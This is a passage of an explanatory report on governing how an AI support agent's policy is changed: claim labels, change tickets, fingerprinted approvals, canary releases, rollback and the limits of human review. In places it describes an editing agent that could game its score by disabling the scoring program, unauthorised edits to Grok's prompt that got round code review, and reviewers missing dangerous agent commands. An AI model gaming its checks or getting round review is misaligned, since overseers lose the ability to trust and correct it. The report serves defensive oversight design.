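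| Field | Dashboard gap | Estimate from the log | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Satisfaction was 18.3 points lower in chats handed to staff | Handing over every chat instead of none would raise satisfaction by 10 points | Handing chats to staff raised satisfaction by 10 points |
| Label | Associational | Causal, by adjustment of logs | Causal, by randomised test |
| Population | All support chats | All support chats | All support chats |
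| Period | March 2–8 | March 2–8 | March 16–22 |
| Metric version | Satisfied, yes or no (version 2) | Same | Same |
| Sample size | 240 staff, 760 agent | 240 staff, 760 agent | 500 staff, 500 agent |
| 95% interval | 12 to 25 points lower | 4 to 16 points higher | 5 to 15 points higher |
| Known confounders | Difficulty, not adjusted for | Difficulty, adjusted for; confidence score, not adjusted for | None, because chance decided |
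| Author | Reporting software | Support analyst | Support analyst |
| Expiry | March 9 | After 30 days, or at the next model or prompt change | After 90 days, or at the next model or prompt change |

The interval around the log estimate accounts only for chance, and only the label and the list of confounders show that the estimate may also be biased. Without them, a reader might trust the log estimate as much as the test, because their intervals are similar in width.

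The claim about the dashboard gap expires first because the Monday job moves the threshold on March 9, which changes the mix of chats that staff receive. The label includes the metric version because a company might reword its satisfaction question, and comparing scores across the two wordings would mix a change in service with a change in measurement.

Other fields may be worth adding. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes recording the assumptions behind every claim based on an agent's records, along with what the claim does not establish. For instance, a signed approval can show that someone approved an action but not that they understood the consequences. Brömme's sample record also includes the version of the organisation's policy that applied at the time. A similar field for the agent's prompt and settings would let software work out when a finding had expired.

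Brömme also suggests measuring how complete the log is by dividing the number of expected events that were logged by the total number expected. If the chat system opened 1,250 conversations and the log contains 1,000 of them, coverage is 80%. The expected number has to come from outside the log, because otherwise missing records would be left out of both counts. The model is conceptual, and Brömme did not test it on a working system.

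### Whether labels change what people conclude

People readily see causes in two-bar charts, which are a natural way to display the dashboard gap between staff and the agent. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) showed 136 online participants the same 100 data points as a two-bar chart, a line graph, a scatter plot and a short text. Each version had a different topic, such as breakfast and school grades. Average agreement with a causal statement was 76.6 out of 100 for the bar chart and 67.3 for the scatter plot. When participants wrote their own conclusions, 34% drew a causal one from the bar chart and 21% from the scatter plot. The topic mattered much more than the chart, and agreement was higher where a causal link was more plausible.

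In a second experiment, with 129 participants and abstract variable names, agreement with the causal statement depended mainly on how coarsely the researchers grouped the data. It averaged 84.8 with two groups, 83.0 with eight and 63.7 with sixteen. Agreement that the variables were correlated also fell, from 92.3 with two groups to 69.8 with sixteen, so some of the drop in causal agreement may have occurred because the pattern was harder to see rather than because participants reasoned more carefully.

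Showing the support figures separately for easy and hard chats would help because it reveals the confounder. Changing the chart style probably isn't enough. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) notes that Xiong and colleagues found the illusion with every type of chart. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) found that people assume causal links between familiar concepts before they see any data, and that these assumptions affect how they read a chart.

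Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested wording more directly in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. For some releases, they suggested matching the wording to the evidence, with "may increase" or "is associated with" for observational studies and "increases" or "can increase" for experiments. For others, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant synonym change. The press offices could accept or reject the suggestions.

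News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had intended to suggest better wording for the press release, and 52% when they hadn't. Caveats appeared in 15% of stories in the first group and 10% in the second. Neither this difference nor the effect on the stories' main claims was statistically significant. Many control releases already used careful wording, so the two groups of releases differed little. When the researchers instead compared releases by their actual wording, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence if the press release headline did, and 32% if it didn't. Caveats appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and almost never when it didn't.

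The trial's 4-point difference in headlines can be labelled causal because it comes from a randomised test. The 28-point difference is associational, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, because the press offices' choices helped determine which releases had careful wording. The trial found no sign that caution made the media less likely to cover a study.

Readers may trust weak findings too much if they aren't labelled as weak. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 US adults an infographic about eye protection against COVID-19. People told the evidence was "low" quality trusted it less than people told nothing about its quality. Telling people it was "high" quality made no significant difference compared with telling them nothing, which suggests that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were strong. If a company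 labelled only its best findings, readers could therefore trust the weak ones just as much.

The wording of a label can also affect whether readers understand how strong the evidence is. A 2005 experiment described by the US food regulator, the FDA, tested ways to show how much evidence supports a health claim on food packaging. According to Packaging World's *Qualified health claims may mislead*, adjectives failed to convey the intended strength of the science, while letter grades conveyed it but had unintended effects. Instead of using adjectives or grades, a company could print the permitted use beside the finding, for example "Do not change the threshold because of this figure", and ask a few managers what they think the instruction means.

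None of these studies tested people who operate agents. Operators see the same dashboard every week, so they might learn the labels better than a newspaper reader would, or they might stop noticing them.

### Similar labels in 2026

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on testing agents, uses parts of this approach to label its own claims by the evidence behind them. Its four categories are counts from the reviewed papers, its own classification of the field, recommendations, and case studies constructed as illustrations. It treats only the counts as findings that follow directly from the papers. The labels apply to whole sections, so they take little effort to write, but they don't distinguish association from causation.

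Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard of safety ratings for 18 AI models. Users can expand a rating to see the benchmarks behind it, and can choose to see results for a whole company or for a single model. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The survey was small and measured only self-reported understanding, but it is a reason to show the limits of a finding next to the number.

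*4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026), a paper from Tencent, gives a specification for an agent that helps bank managers review staff performance. The specification marks outcome metrics such as deposit completion as "display only", so the agent may report them but not explain why a target was missed. For metrics such as how often staff visit customers, the agent may interpret the data using fixed rules and hedged words such as "suggests".

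In the published sample answer, however, the agent calls low visit frequency the "primary driver" of weak growth, although it has only compared that frequency with the regional average. Under the specification, what the agent may interpret depends on the type of metric and on experts' views of what causes what. A scheme based on evidence would label the comparison associational and disallow "driver", no matter how plausible the experts found the causal claim.

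### When a model writes the label

Many companies will want an AI model to analyse the metrics and write the labels too. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, tested an agent that answers business questions from a large online marketplace's data. They asked it 50 questions three times each, using two model configurations, Fast and Reasoning.

Reasoning gave answers based on real data in 73% of runs, compared with 21% for Fast, which often refused early. But Reasoning changed the tables it used or its interpretation of the query between runs on 41 of the 50 questions. On eight more, the interpretation stayed the same but the values changed, which left one stable question, compared with none for Fast. With only three runs per question, the true instability could be higher.

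In one case, the agent's revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the correct answer, but it used the wrong source table and skipped the breakdown needed to explain the change. In 30 Reasoning runs on finance questions, the agent failed to use the required table in 15 and skipped the expected breakdown in 27. The study covers one company's agent and doesn't name the models, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

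A correct claim label doesn't guarantee that figures are comparable from week to week. A model could truthfully label the staff–agent gap "associational" every Monday while calculating it from different tables each time. Managers would then mistake a change in the query for a trend in satisfaction. The population, period and metric version should therefore come from a saved query, not from the model's description of what it did. For any metric that could affect the policy, the company could fix the query in advance and let the model write only the commentary.

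Models also mislabel findings. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on invented scenarios with data and a known causal structure. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could reveal an effect when they couldn't, which is equivalent to labelling an association "causal, by adjustment of logs". GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with right-or-wrong answers in the more realistic of two exams, while the other models passed between 59.2% and 81.4%.

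Even GPT-6 Astra had trouble with margins of error on the harder exam. Across the models, 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, usually because they were centred correctly but too narrow. Tested statistical code should therefore fill in the interval field. Real logs may also be harder to label than these scenarios, which described the causal structure in words, because a company's log doesn't record why customers ask for a person.

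*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that agents should inspect data and explain a method's assumptions but should not draw causal conclusions. Under that rule, a model could draft the fields and assign the descriptive and associational labels, but a person would have to approve any causal claim based on logs. This division seems sensible for most of the models tested, though it may become too cautious as they improve.

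### Ignored, inflated or costly labels

People may ignore labels. In the chart experiments, some participants repeated that "correlation is not causation" without seeming to understand it, and a few then denied that the data showed a correlation at all. Claims may also get stronger as a finding passes from one document to another. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the research they cited and found that 27.2% of guideline statements used stronger causal language than the cited studies, and 34.9% of recommendations used stronger language than the statements supporting them. Some of these differences may have had other justifications, but a similar process could easily turn "associated with" in an analyst's note into "caused by" in a request to change a prompt.

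Software can prevent much of this without relying on readers' attention:

- The dashboard refuses to publish a finding with an empty field. It gives every new comparison the associational label by default.
- To use the randomised label, an analyst has to enter an experiment number, which the software checks against the record of random assignments.
- A summary that combines several findings takes the weakest label among them.
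- A word filter flags causal verbs in findings that lack a causal label.
- A finding expires when the prompt, model, threshold or metric definition changes in a way its label doesn't allow for.
- The system that controls the live settings rejects any request that relies only on associational or expired findings.

The last rule would stop the Monday job even if nobody read the labels. Kolli and colleagues likewise argue that giving an analytics agent definitions and guidance isn't enough and that the workflow has to enforce the required steps, but they did not test a system that enforces them.

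The time required is a more serious objection. In one study, writing and reviewing a detailed model answer took a data scientist a few hours per question. At three hours each, 50 questions would take 150 hours. A claim label takes much less time because software can copy most of its fields from the query. Listing confounders and running sensitivity analyses take the most time, so a company could reserve that work for findings that someone wants to use in a policy change. Most dashboard figures would keep their default labels, which require no staff time.

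Software can confirm that an analyst listed confounders, but not that the list is complete, and an analyst under pressure to get a change approved may leave some out. It also can't determine whether the metric was worth improving, so the claim that refunding every customer raises ratings could receive the strongest label.

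## Keeping analytics separate from policy changes

A claim label can stop a weak finding from changing the policy only if something checks the label first. At the support company, nothing checks it, because the same Monday job calculates the ratings gap and writes the new threshold. Removing the job's permission to write the threshold fixes this. The job can still read every rating and recommend a threshold, but its recommendation goes into a policy change ticket, a recorded request that states the evidence, owner, test plan, approval and rollback plan. Change control is the set of rules for who may then make the change, what evidence they need and which checks are required.

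Software teams have worked this way for decades. For agents, many of the designs are recent proposals without results from real use.

### Permission to read, propose and write

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that run networks and cloud services, distinguishes proposing a change from executing it. A system can be allowed to draft a change without being able to apply it. Under this separation, the Monday job would be able to read the ratings and open tickets but would have no password for the live settings.

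*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 AI systems for cloud operations. Fourteen only gave advice, six could choose which data to inspect but changed nothing, and two could make changes. Both worked within strict limits, and neither came with a controlled comparison of results in production. These systems diagnose faulty services rather than tune agents, but a company deciding what its analytics software may do has the same lack of evidence.

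The separation also has to protect the measurements. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which one agent repeatedly edits a coding agent's prompt, tools and memory. The editing agent can't write to the logs, the scoring program or the model settings. Otherwise, it could raise the score by disabling the scoring program or switching to a stronger model. Likewise, the support company's job shouldn't be able to change the satisfaction question or the saved query that calculates the gap.

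### A simulated care home

In *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026) tested whether it helps to let a model assess a situation but not set the policy. They simulated a care home with 30 residents over 200 days. Each resident had a loneliness score from 0 to 1. The home could hold social events for everyone and arrange visits for residents whose loneliness exceeded a threshold. The policy set the intensity of the events, the threshold for visits, and the probability that an eligible resident got one.

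In the separated version, a language model rated every seven days how much the loneliest residents needed events or visits. Fixed formulas turned the average ratings into small policy changes. For example, if the average rating for visits was above 0.75, the formulas lowered the threshold by 0.02 and raised the probability of a visit by 0.05, within set limits. In the direct version, the model received the summary figures and chose the three policy numbers itself, within the same limits.

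| Arrangement | Average final loneliness |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.717 |
| Fixed policy | 0.674 |
| Model assesses; a simple rule switches events between two intensities | 0.680 |
| Model sets the policy directly | 0.687 |
| Model assesses; bounded formulas adjust the policy | 0.607 |

The figures are averages over four random starting conditions that the researchers had not used in development. Loneliness was 11.7% lower with the formulas than with direct control (p = 0.002). Direct control did slightly worse than the fixed policy, though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.385). Zhong and colleagues credit the formulas' small, consistent changes to the settings, which swung back and forth under direct control.

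Much of the benefit in their results may simply have come from more visits. In every run, the formulas made visits more available until both visit settings reached the most generous values allowed. The fixed policy kept the less generous starting values, and the researchers didn't test a fixed policy with the most generous ones. Changing the maximum step from 0.05 to 0.03 or 0.08 made no difference to loneliness, which also weakens the case for small steps. In that check, two of the four starting conditions averaged 0.636 under the standard settings, too far from 0.607 to fit the reported standard deviation of 0.020. The model was Llama 3 8B, which is small and old, so a current model might control the policy better.

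The controller in the best arrangement was also fully automatic, so the simulation provides some evidence about separating assessment from control and about taking small steps, but none about human approval.

### What a ticket records

According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a study of agents that process credit applications, every change should have a cause, a test, an approver and a rollback path under model risk rules. An edit to an agent's prompt or rules can have all four, because a reviewer can compare it with the previous version and an engineer can restore that version. An update to a model's weights is harder to review because reviewers can't break it down into separate, identifiable changes.

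A ticket also needs a testable prediction of what the change will do. In Lin and colleagues' loop, each edit comes with the failure that prompted it, the suspected cause, a list of tasks it should fix and a list of tasks it might break. The next round of tests checks both lists, and the loop reverts edits that didn't work. The predictions were reliable for fixes but poor for breakages. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) uses a similar record and counts unexpected failures separately from those the editing agent had predicted.

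The person who proposes a change should therefore not be the only one to list its risks. At the support company, the head of the staff team should help fill in the risks field, since they will know how many extra chats the team can take before the queue grows.

### Two tickets for the handover example

On Monday, March 9, the job opens a ticket to lower the threshold from 0.60 to 0.58, so that the agent keeps more chats, instead of changing it directly. The ticket cites the finding that satisfaction was 18.3 points lower in chats handed to staff. The ticket system rejects the request because the finding is labelled associational. An analyst rewrites the ticket to request a randomised test, which the label permits. The test also needs a ticket because it changes the policy for the customers in it.

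| Field | Ticket 1: run a test | Ticket 2: change the routing |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | March 9 | March 23 |
| Evidence | Dashboard gap (associational) | Test of March 16–22 (causal, by randomised test) |
| Exact change | For one week, a random half of all chats goes to staff | Staff get every hard chat and the agent gets every easy one |
| Owner | Support analyst | Head of support |
| Prediction | Staff satisfy 50% of hard chats and the agent 20% | Staff satisfy 50% of hard chats, the agent satisfies 85% of easy ones, and handovers fall from 240 to 200 per 1,000 chats |
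| What may get worse | Queues, because staff answer 500 chats instead of 240 | Some easy chats that staff would have handled better |
| Result that would prove it wrong | The 95% interval for the difference on hard chats includes zero | In the first full week, satisfaction is below 43% on hard chats or below 82.5% on easy ones |
| Test and release | All chats, March 16–22 | Offline tests, then 10% of chats for a week, then all chats |
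| Approver | Head of support | Head of customer service |
| Way back | Restore policy version 14 | Restore policy version 14 |
| Final decision | March 23 | May 4, after four weeks on all chats |

In both tickets, software classifies a chat as hard or easy from the customer's first message, before anyone has answered it.

The analyst sets the length of the test with a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two satisfaction rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

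7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² chats.

Detecting a difference between 50% and 20% on hard chats takes about 36 chats per group, while detecting one between 90% and 85% on easy chats takes about 683. A week's traffic gives each group about 100 hard chats and 400 easy ones. That is more than enough for the hard chats, but it gives only a 57% chance of detecting the difference on easy ones. Reaching 683 easy chats per group would take about 12 days. If the company only wanted to know about hard chats, it could randomise those alone and have enough data in two and a half days.

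Suppose that in the test, staff satisfy 50 of 100 customers with hard chats, and the agent satisfies 20 of 100. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 43. On easy chats, staff lead by 5 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 9.6. The second ticket is therefore a request to send the hard chats to staff, since that is where they clearly help most.

The company expects this change to raise overall satisfaction from 77.2% to 78.0%. Confirming such a small rise would take about 43,000 chats per group, or more than a year and a half of traffic. The ticket instead gives separate predicted rates for hard and easy chats, which the company can check within a week. Each rollback limit is about two standard errors below its prediction, so if both predictions are correct, the chance of an unnecessary rollback is about one in twenty.

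### Testing and approving one exact change

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out rules for testing a change that software has proposed. Before drawing fresh test cases, the company must freeze the new version and decide how much improvement would make the change worthwhile and how much decline it would tolerate in anything else the agent does. If anyone uses the results to revise the version, the revision needs new test cases. Some requirements, such as limits on which tools the agent can use, act as vetoes, as LinkedIn's business rules do.

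The rule about fresh cases matters in practice. Lin and colleagues' loop raised a coding agent's success rate from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds, but those scores came from the same 89 tasks the loop was optimising on. On 500 tasks from a different benchmark, the final version solved 75.6% and the original solved 75.2%, though the final version used 12% fewer tokens.

Lonkar also wants a more trusted procedure, such as human review, to rescore a separate sample for every new version. A new prompt may change the agent's style in a way that happens to raise its scores from an automated grader, so a grader that was accurate for the old version may score the new one too high. Lonkar simulated this problem statistically but did not test the framework on a real agent.

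Approval should apply only to the version that passed the tests. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a prototype agent that creates dashboards from company data. When a user approves an action, the software stores a fingerprint, a short code computed from the exact tool and inputs. If the agent then changes the query or even the date range, the fingerprint no longer matches and the user has to approve again. Wu and colleagues consider this stronger than a confirmation message, which isn't tied to any particular action. In ten test scenarios with deliberately introduced faults, the agent took no unapproved action outside the system.

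In the second ticket, this rule would require a new approval if an engineer corrected a typing error in the agent's prompt after approval, because a changed word can alter how a model behaves. The credit study also stores fingerprints from before and after each change in a log that reveals whether anyone has deleted or reordered an entry. All 43,814 records from its experiments passed that check. Software approved every change in the experiments, so they show that such a log works but don't show whether people would approve the right changes.

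### Canary release and rollback

In a canary release, the company gives the new version to a small share of customers before everyone else. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending it 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back if error rates or user satisfaction get worse. At a company with 1,000 chats a week, that is 7 to 29 chats. From so few, the company might notice that the agent crashes or replies in the wrong language, but not that satisfaction has fallen by five points. Under the second ticket, the company therefore runs the canary for a week and monitors the change for four weeks after full release.

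Small simulated canaries have the same limitation. *ANNEAL* (2026) runs each proposed fix to an agent through up to eight scenarios in a sandbox and requires a score of at least 0.8. With eight scenarios and no partial credit, a fix has to pass at least seven. A fix that fails each scenario with a probability of one in five would still meet that requirement about half the time.

If a prediction fails, the company goes back to the previous version. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) recommends republishing the old content under a new version number instead of reusing the old number. The system can then reject every permission it issued under the faulty version without restoring ones it had cancelled earlier. After a rollback, ANNEAL makes its confidence requirement 20% stricter and relaxes it over the next 50 tasks, so that the loop doesn't immediately apply another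 doubtful fix.

Lonkar points out that a rollback restores the settings but can't undo what the agent has already done. If a faulty prompt caused the agent to pay refunds or send emails, restoring the old prompt won't reverse them. Memories the agent wrote under the faulty version may also survive, so the rollback plan in the ticket should cover memory as well as the prompt and settings. A small canary release is especially valuable for irreversible actions because it limits how many occur before someone notices the problem.

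### Why software has to enforce the process

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already had a review process for changes to the prompt of its chatbot Grok when someone got around it in May 2025. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, an unauthorised edit told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions from users of X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI admitted that the edit had circumvented its code review and promised checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It didn't identify the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review.

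It had happened before, in February, when an xAI employee added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. Users discovered the instruction because they could see Grok's prompt.

People made both of these changes, but the weakness would be the same if automatic loops had made them. Any person or program that can edit the live prompt can bypass a rule requiring review. The support company should let only its release system write to the live settings, and that system should accept only versions whose fingerprint matches the one on an approved ticket.

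The release system's fingerprint has to cover the whole policy, including the complete instructions that reach the model, because a check on the prompt file alone could miss a change caused by other code. In a third incident, on July 7, 2025, an update to other code unexpectedly brought old instructions back into Grok's prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, which had been posting antisemitic content. xAI experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May so that the public could review changes, but Willison found that this line was missing from the published history,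 which xAI updated by hand.

Goujon would keep the policy where agents can't edit it and require signatures from two people, but concedes there is no strong technical defence against a legitimate signatory who approves a malicious policy.

An outside supplier can also change an agent's behaviour by updating its model, without anyone at the company opening a ticket. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent after every such update until it passes its tests again. During a suspension, the support company would have to send all 1,000 weekly chats to staff who normally answer 240. If the supplier allows it, the company could instead stay on a fixed model version and open a ticket before each upgrade, which would be much less disruptive. *AURA* (2026) describes a similar practice for a system that diagnoses faults in recommendation software, whose prompts are retested against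 past results before each model upgrade.

### Restrictions and emergencies

Goujon proposes different rules for loosening a policy and tightening it. A change that gives agents more freedom, such as a higher spending limit, requires both signatures in advance. It must also wait for a minimum time after the previous change, because correcting too quickly can cause oscillation. Either signatory can tighten the policy alone, with immediate effect, and notify others afterwards. Goujon reasons that refusing an action creates no new security risk. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from Santander's AI lab, suggests a similar rule for agents in finance, which would need documented human approval to gain authority but could lose it immediately after a violation. Neither proposal has been tried in a working company.

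The asymmetry makes sense for permissions such as spending limits, but a restriction can still do harm. Raising the support agent's threshold to 1.0 would restrict the agent but overwhelm the staff. A medical agent would become more dangerous if it lost permission to recommend the emergency room. Goujon partly allows for this by limiting immediate changes to options already in the signed policy and by monitoring their effect on availability.

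The support company could prepare its emergency options in the same way, for example by letting the manager on duty switch off the refund tool or restore the last approved prompt without a second signature. Both options are safer than writing a new instruction during an incident, because the company can test them in advance. Sometimes a new instruction is unavoidable, as OpenAI judged when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt late at night. In that case, the manager should open a ticket straight afterwards, and the instruction should expire after a few days unless it passes the normal tests, so that temporary fixes don't gradually become permanent policy.

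Some companies may want an alarm to trigger the emergency option automatically. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a customer-management system in which alerts based on telemetry can suspend an agent. This gives the analytics system some power over the policy, but only to stop the agent. A false alarm would interrupt some service until a person restarted the agent.

### The cost in time and work

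The Monday job could change the threshold within a day. With the two tickets, the new routing reaches all customers on April 6, four weeks after the first ticket, and the company makes its final decision four weeks after that.

Delaying this change does little harm. The new routing should satisfy about 8 more customers per 1,000 chats, so a four-week delay means about 32 fewer satisfied customers in total. If the company had followed the dashboard and ended handovers, it would have satisfied about 52 fewer customers every week. Delay would do more harm if a change fixed a serious fault, which is why the company needs its emergency options.

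Stricter statistics require larger samples. Lonkar's method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs many test cases because it assumes only that scores lie within a fixed range. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 test cases, each scored under both the old version and the new one. Checking the automated grader to the same precision takes about 9,600 more, because its errors can span twice the range. A company could generate that many cases automatically, but having people rescore 9,600 of them for each new prompt would rarely be worthwhile.

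Staff time is probably the largest expense. Goujon estimates that running and governing agents across an information system with 500 components costs about €450,000 a year, including €270,000 for two full-time staff. These figures are planning assumptions, not measurements, and they exclude the cost of building the system.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* warns that teams bypass heavy change procedures when a change is urgent, creating an unofficial process with no records. AWS recommends matching the amount of testing and approval to the type of change, such as a new prompt, tool or model, and to its effect on the business. A small rewording with no business effect would move through quickly, while a new tool with legal consequences would get a full review. AWS also advises companies to use standard request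 forms, involve business staff as well as engineers, and track how long approvals take.

AWS provides no data on how well this works, and a change's effect can be hard to judge in advance. The lines that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July looked like instructions about tone, so a company that sorted changes by apparent size could have sent them through the quick route.

Testing capacity also limits how many changes a company can make. Each test of a five-point difference on easy chats takes 12 days, so the support company could run about 30 such tests a year, one after another. Software that writes a new prompt every day would propose more than ten times as many changes as the company could test.

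## What human review adds and how it fails

Both of the support company's tickets name a person who has to approve the change. Tests can show that new routing raises satisfaction, and fingerprints can show that the release system installed the right version. Neither can show that the company should want the change, but the argument for human approval is that a person can judge this. The head of customer service can ask whether ratings still reflect solved problems. They may know that a product recall starts next week, which isn't in any log. They can consider harms that nobody measures, such as the distress of a bereaved customer who gets a cheerful automated reply. Unlike a scheduled job, they can also be held accountable if the change goes badly.

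All of this describes what a reviewer could do. Studies of what reviewers actually do are much less encouraging.

### Questioning the metric

The team behind goose, an open-source coding agent, uses human review to keep its feedback loop from optimizing only for the benchmark score. *Self-improving agents still need humans* (Osinga, 2026) describes how goose runs a benchmark, compares a failed attempt at a task with another agent's successful one, and explains the difference. A person then reads several of these explanations, decides what general lesson to draw from them, and asks goose to implement it. Osinga argues that without this step, the agent might write separate instructions for each benchmark task, which would raise the score without helping users.

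The loop led to two fixes. Goose sometimes kept exploring after it had enough information to finish, so the team began telling it how many turns it had used. The comparisons also showed that the team had accidentally deleted the tool that let goose look at image files on disk. Both fixes should help in ordinary use as well as on the benchmark.

This is one team's account, and it includes no comparison with an unsupervised loop. An AI can also question a metric, as the AI judge in Park and Choi's experiment did when it objected to unverified signups. According to *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, some developers stay closely involved for a more practical reason, because a person can often fix in seconds code that an agent keeps getting wrong. Both reasons could weaken as agents improve, and Osinga says only that the loop needs people "for now".

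### Overrides, unmeasured harms and blame

Governments have relied on human oversight for longer than most companies that run agents have. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise the discretion of the person deciding, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people can't reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

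Some of that research suggests that people use knowledge the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many errors made by a screening tool. Elsewhere, overrides often made decisions worse. US judges frequently ignored recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Letting reviewers override recommendations helps only if they can tell when a recommendation is wrong.

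Reviewers may also struggle to weigh what the metric leaves out. In simulated court decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. People often don't notice this shift. A ticket that opens with a 10-point rise in satisfaction could have the same effect on a manager who is meant to weigh everything else. Green suggests one promising remedy, asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's. For example, the head of customer service could list the likely harms of new routing before reading the test result.

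Green argues that oversight rules let leaders and suppliers shift blame onto staff who have little control over the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology's suppliers blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At the support company, whoever chose the metric and set up the loop should therefore answer for a bad change along with the person who approved it.

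Green's evidence is about people checking individual decisions, such as whether to detain a particular defendant. A policy change sets the rule for thousands of later decisions, and the reviewer can usually wait for a test before deciding. Green's proposed solution is closer to reviewing a policy change, because it would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Green's review is therefore a strong argument against relying on a manager's signature, but not against examining a rule before it takes effect.

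### Approving out of habit

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, so they are useful for studying routine approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. To test whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, although people who click quickly may be overrepresented in the later group. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

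Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Participants did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment with simulated agent actions. When the agent asked about actions one at a time, participants approved 96 of the 238 requests that exceeded its authority, or 40%. The gap between the two experiments suggests that catch rates depend heavily on the task, so a company can't assume either figure applies to its own reviewers.

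Sometimes an approval request doesn't give the reviewer enough information to decide sensibly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, approving a script by name authorises whatever code is inside it. A ticket containing only "change the threshold from 0.60 to 0.58" has the same weakness if the approver can't see which chats would move.

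Reviewing may also get harder the longer people do it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. The paper connects this to the "irony of automation", described in 1983, in which an operator becomes less prepared to step in as the system does more by itself. It also discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from tasks other than approving policy changes.

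*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more work than people can properly review, and warns that this can happen long before anything visibly fails. Daily prompt rewrites might overload reviewers in this way, though two tickets in a month won't.

People may review policy changes more critically than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run commands, and a policy ticket resembles a plan more than a command. However, users may reject plans more often because plans contain more to disagree with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

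### Outside approval and failed changes

DORA, a research group now part of Google, studies how companies build and release software. For *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), it surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or closely with technology. It grouped them by how often they released changes, how long each change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from faults, and how many changes caused faults. Respondents whose organisations required a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews changes) to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest-performing group.

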